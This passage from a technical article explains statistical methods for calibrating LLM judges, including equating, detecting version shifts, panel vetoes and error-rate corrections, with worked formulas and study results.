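A constant offset also fails where judges compress the scale, as Sunkavalli's did on two of the four English essay sets. If a judge scores weak answers 1 point too high and strong answers 3 points too low, and both are equally common, its average is 1 point too low. Adding 1 point to every score corrects the average, but strong answers are still 2 points too low and weak ones are now 2 points too high.

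Linear equating, a straight-line correction, can stretch or squeeze the scale as well as shift it. In the audit, it reduced the error to 154 points with 100 anchors, although the improvement over 160 was too small to rule out chance. Equipercentile equating, or quantile matching, can also bend the scale. For example, it converts a score at the 80th percentile of the judge's scores into the score at the 80th percentile of the human scores. Sunkavalli attributes its 178-point error to overfitting, meaning that the method fitted chance patterns in the anchor sample.

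There is a likelier explanation. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, and the judges' correlations with them averaged 0.515. A method that gives a judge's scores the same average and spread as the human scores then leaves an error of about

$$180\sqrt{2(1 - 0.515)} \approx 177$$

however many anchors there are. The best-fitting straight line leaves

$$180\sqrt{1 - 0.515^2} \approx 154$$

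Both results match the audit, so its linear method was probably a best-fitting line, and its quantile matching performed about as well as it could.

The best-fitting line minimises error on individual essays by pulling uncertain scores towards the average. The corrected scores therefore have only about half the spread of the human ones, and far too few essays would score above 900. Quantile matching keeps the spread, so it is better for comparing score distributions or estimating how many essays reach a given level, although its errors on individual essays are larger.

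*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) aims for comparable scores and recommends matching the mean and standard deviation:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \mu_H + \frac{\sigma_H}{\sigma_J}(x - \mu_J)$$

Here *x* is the judge's original score, and μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations of the human scores (*H*) and the judge's scores (*J*) on the anchor set. The study provides a fixed set of 32 anchor items to run with every new judge. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) uses quantile matching instead, because it treats judges' scores as ordered ratings. It updates the percentiles as new scores come in.

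A more flexible correction needs more anchors. Mukherjee and colleagues tested straight-line corrections and found that with fewer than about 40 anchors, the 95% interval for the benefit included zero. The 32 anchors they recommend may still be enough, because they were selected to work well across judges. The advantage of selected anchors over randomly chosen ones almost disappeared at 128 anchors. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear method with a neural network. With 100 anchors, the linear method matched the score distribution better, and the two were equally accurate on individual items. With 1,500 anchors, the neural network was better on every measure.

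The anchors also have to come from the task being scored. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval. An offset calculated from MT-Bench would have made its MindEval scores even less accurate.

### Detecting a new version

A model update can make a calibration obsolete, since all five version changes in the essay audit shifted severity. To detect a shift, a developer can have the new version score the same anchor essays as the old one and test whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain:

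$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{m}}$$

Here *d̄* is the average difference between the two versions' scores, *s_d* is the standard deviation of the differences, and *m* is the number of essays. Comparing scores for the same essay removes differences in essay quality, which would otherwise hide all but the largest shifts.

With 20 essays, this test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in 4% to 6% of cases. It detected the fifth less often, because the change from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by only 19 points. In the audit, *s_d* was at least 47 points, so the standard error with 20 essays was at least 10.5, too large to detect a 19-point shift reliably. With 100 essays, the test detected this shift 99% of the time.

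The test needs no human scores, but it does need the old version's scores, which a developer should save in advance because the provider may withdraw that version. Once the test detects a shift, human-scored anchors can correct it. On average, calibrating Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 essays removed the false 133-point drop between them, although any single calibration could still be off by about 13 points.

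### Judges that seldom reject anything

A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts is lenient if it accepts too many bad outputs. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

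The aim was to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The table shows the error in that estimate for the six models whose feedback people had checked:

| Method | Maximum error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, with 9.7% of verdicts missing | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing the data | 4.8 |
| Veto by 4 of 14 judges, after repairing the data | 2.8 |
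| Regression without human labels | 15.8 |
| Regression with five human-labelled sets | 1.2 |

The veto rejects an output if at least four judges reject it, so a minority can overrule the judges that accept nearly everything. Comparing the veto's error of 2.8 with the majority's 14.8 exaggerates its advantage, because many of the majority's errors came from verdicts that were missing or in the wrong format. With those verdicts repaired, the majority's error was 4.8. The veto works almost as well without the repairs, which is useful in practice. But it depends on human labels, since Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four because it gave the smallest error on the labelled data.

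An estimate of the share of valid feedback can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. The veto accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback and 69.1% of the invalid feedback. If 7.5% of all feedback is invalid, the veto wrongly rejects 4.2% of the total and wrongly accepts 5.2%. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimated share of valid feedback is only 1 point too high. But 9.4% of the verdicts are wrong, while accepting everything would get only 7.5% wrong. Changing the threshold can't fully solve this, because all 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback. Giving more weight to accurate judges wouldn't catch these cases either, and it helped little in Kohli's study.

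The regression doesn't try to correct individual verdicts. It estimates how often each judge accepts valid and invalid feedback, then finds the share of valid feedback that best explains the judges' acceptance rates. For a single judge, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here θ is the true share of good outputs, *p* is the share of all outputs the judge accepts, *q₁* is the share of good outputs it accepts, and *q₀* is the share of bad outputs it rejects. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones. If it accepts 66% of a chatbot's answers, the corrected share of good answers is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1), or 60%.

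The correction is unstable for judges that barely distinguish good outputs from bad ones, because its denominator is then close to zero. For a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback, the denominator is 0.21. Overestimating the 96% by one point would lower the corrected share by about 4 points. The regression reduces this problem by combining 14 judges and fitting them to known results. It matched the veto with one human-labelled set, and five sets reduced its error to 1.2 points. This isn't strictly comparable with the veto's 2.8, which is the largest error across six sets. Fitting on five of the six sets leaves only one for testing, so the 1.2 is an average of single errors.

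These corrections also assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every system. If they are, and the judge is better than chance, even its uncorrected acceptance rates rank the systems correctly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) finds that this ranking result holds for two-level scoring under mild assumptions, but not generally for scales with three or more levels.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows what can happen when the assumption that a judge's error rates are the same across models is false. Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions. The denominator of the correction was 0.382 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.094 for Gemma 3 12B, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using one model's error rates to correct both produced a confident estimate that pointed in the wrong direction. Labelling a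 sample of each model's answers avoids this but gives up much of the saving from using a judge.

### Removing shared errors without human labels

*CARE* (2026) tries to separate quality from other factors that influence many judges at once, such as length and style. It infers these factors from patterns in the judges' scores and adjusts the combined score for them. In tests with panels of 11 to 20 small models, it was more accurate than simple averaging or majority voting.

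Scores alone can't always distinguish an answer's quality from the judges' bias. Suppose every judge adds the same bonus *c* to an answer of quality *q*. The judges would give the same scores if the answer's quality were *q* + *c* and there were no bonus. Any method that separates the two without human labels therefore relies on assumptions about how quality and bias behave. Editing the rubric to make judges agree more doesn't solve this problem, since they may all still add the bonus.

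| Remedy | Requires | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging a panel | Every judge's score for every item | Much of the noise and some judge-by-item interaction | The panel's average severity and its shared errors |
| Rotation | A fixed panel, but only one judge per answer | Differences in severity, from average scores only | Scores for single answers that depend on the judge, and shared errors |
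| Constant offset | About 10 to 100 anchors from the same task | Average severity, including severity that all judges share | Disagreement about particular items, and severity that varies with quality |
| Straight-line correction or quantile matching | About 40 anchors or more, and many more for flexible curves | Severity, including some that varies with quality | Disagreement about particular items |
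| Re-scoring anchors after an update | 20 to 100 anchors and the old version's scores | Nothing, but it detects a shift in severity | The shift itself, until the developer recalibrates |
| Minority veto | A panel, and human labels to set the threshold | Some leniency in the overall pass rate | Many wrong verdicts, including all errors that no judge notices |
| Correction from error rates | Human labels, preferably for every system tested | Bias in the overall pass rate | Wrong verdicts on individual outputs |
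| Modelling hidden factors | Many judges, and assumptions about how they err | Some shared habits, such as favouring length | Shared errors that look like quality |
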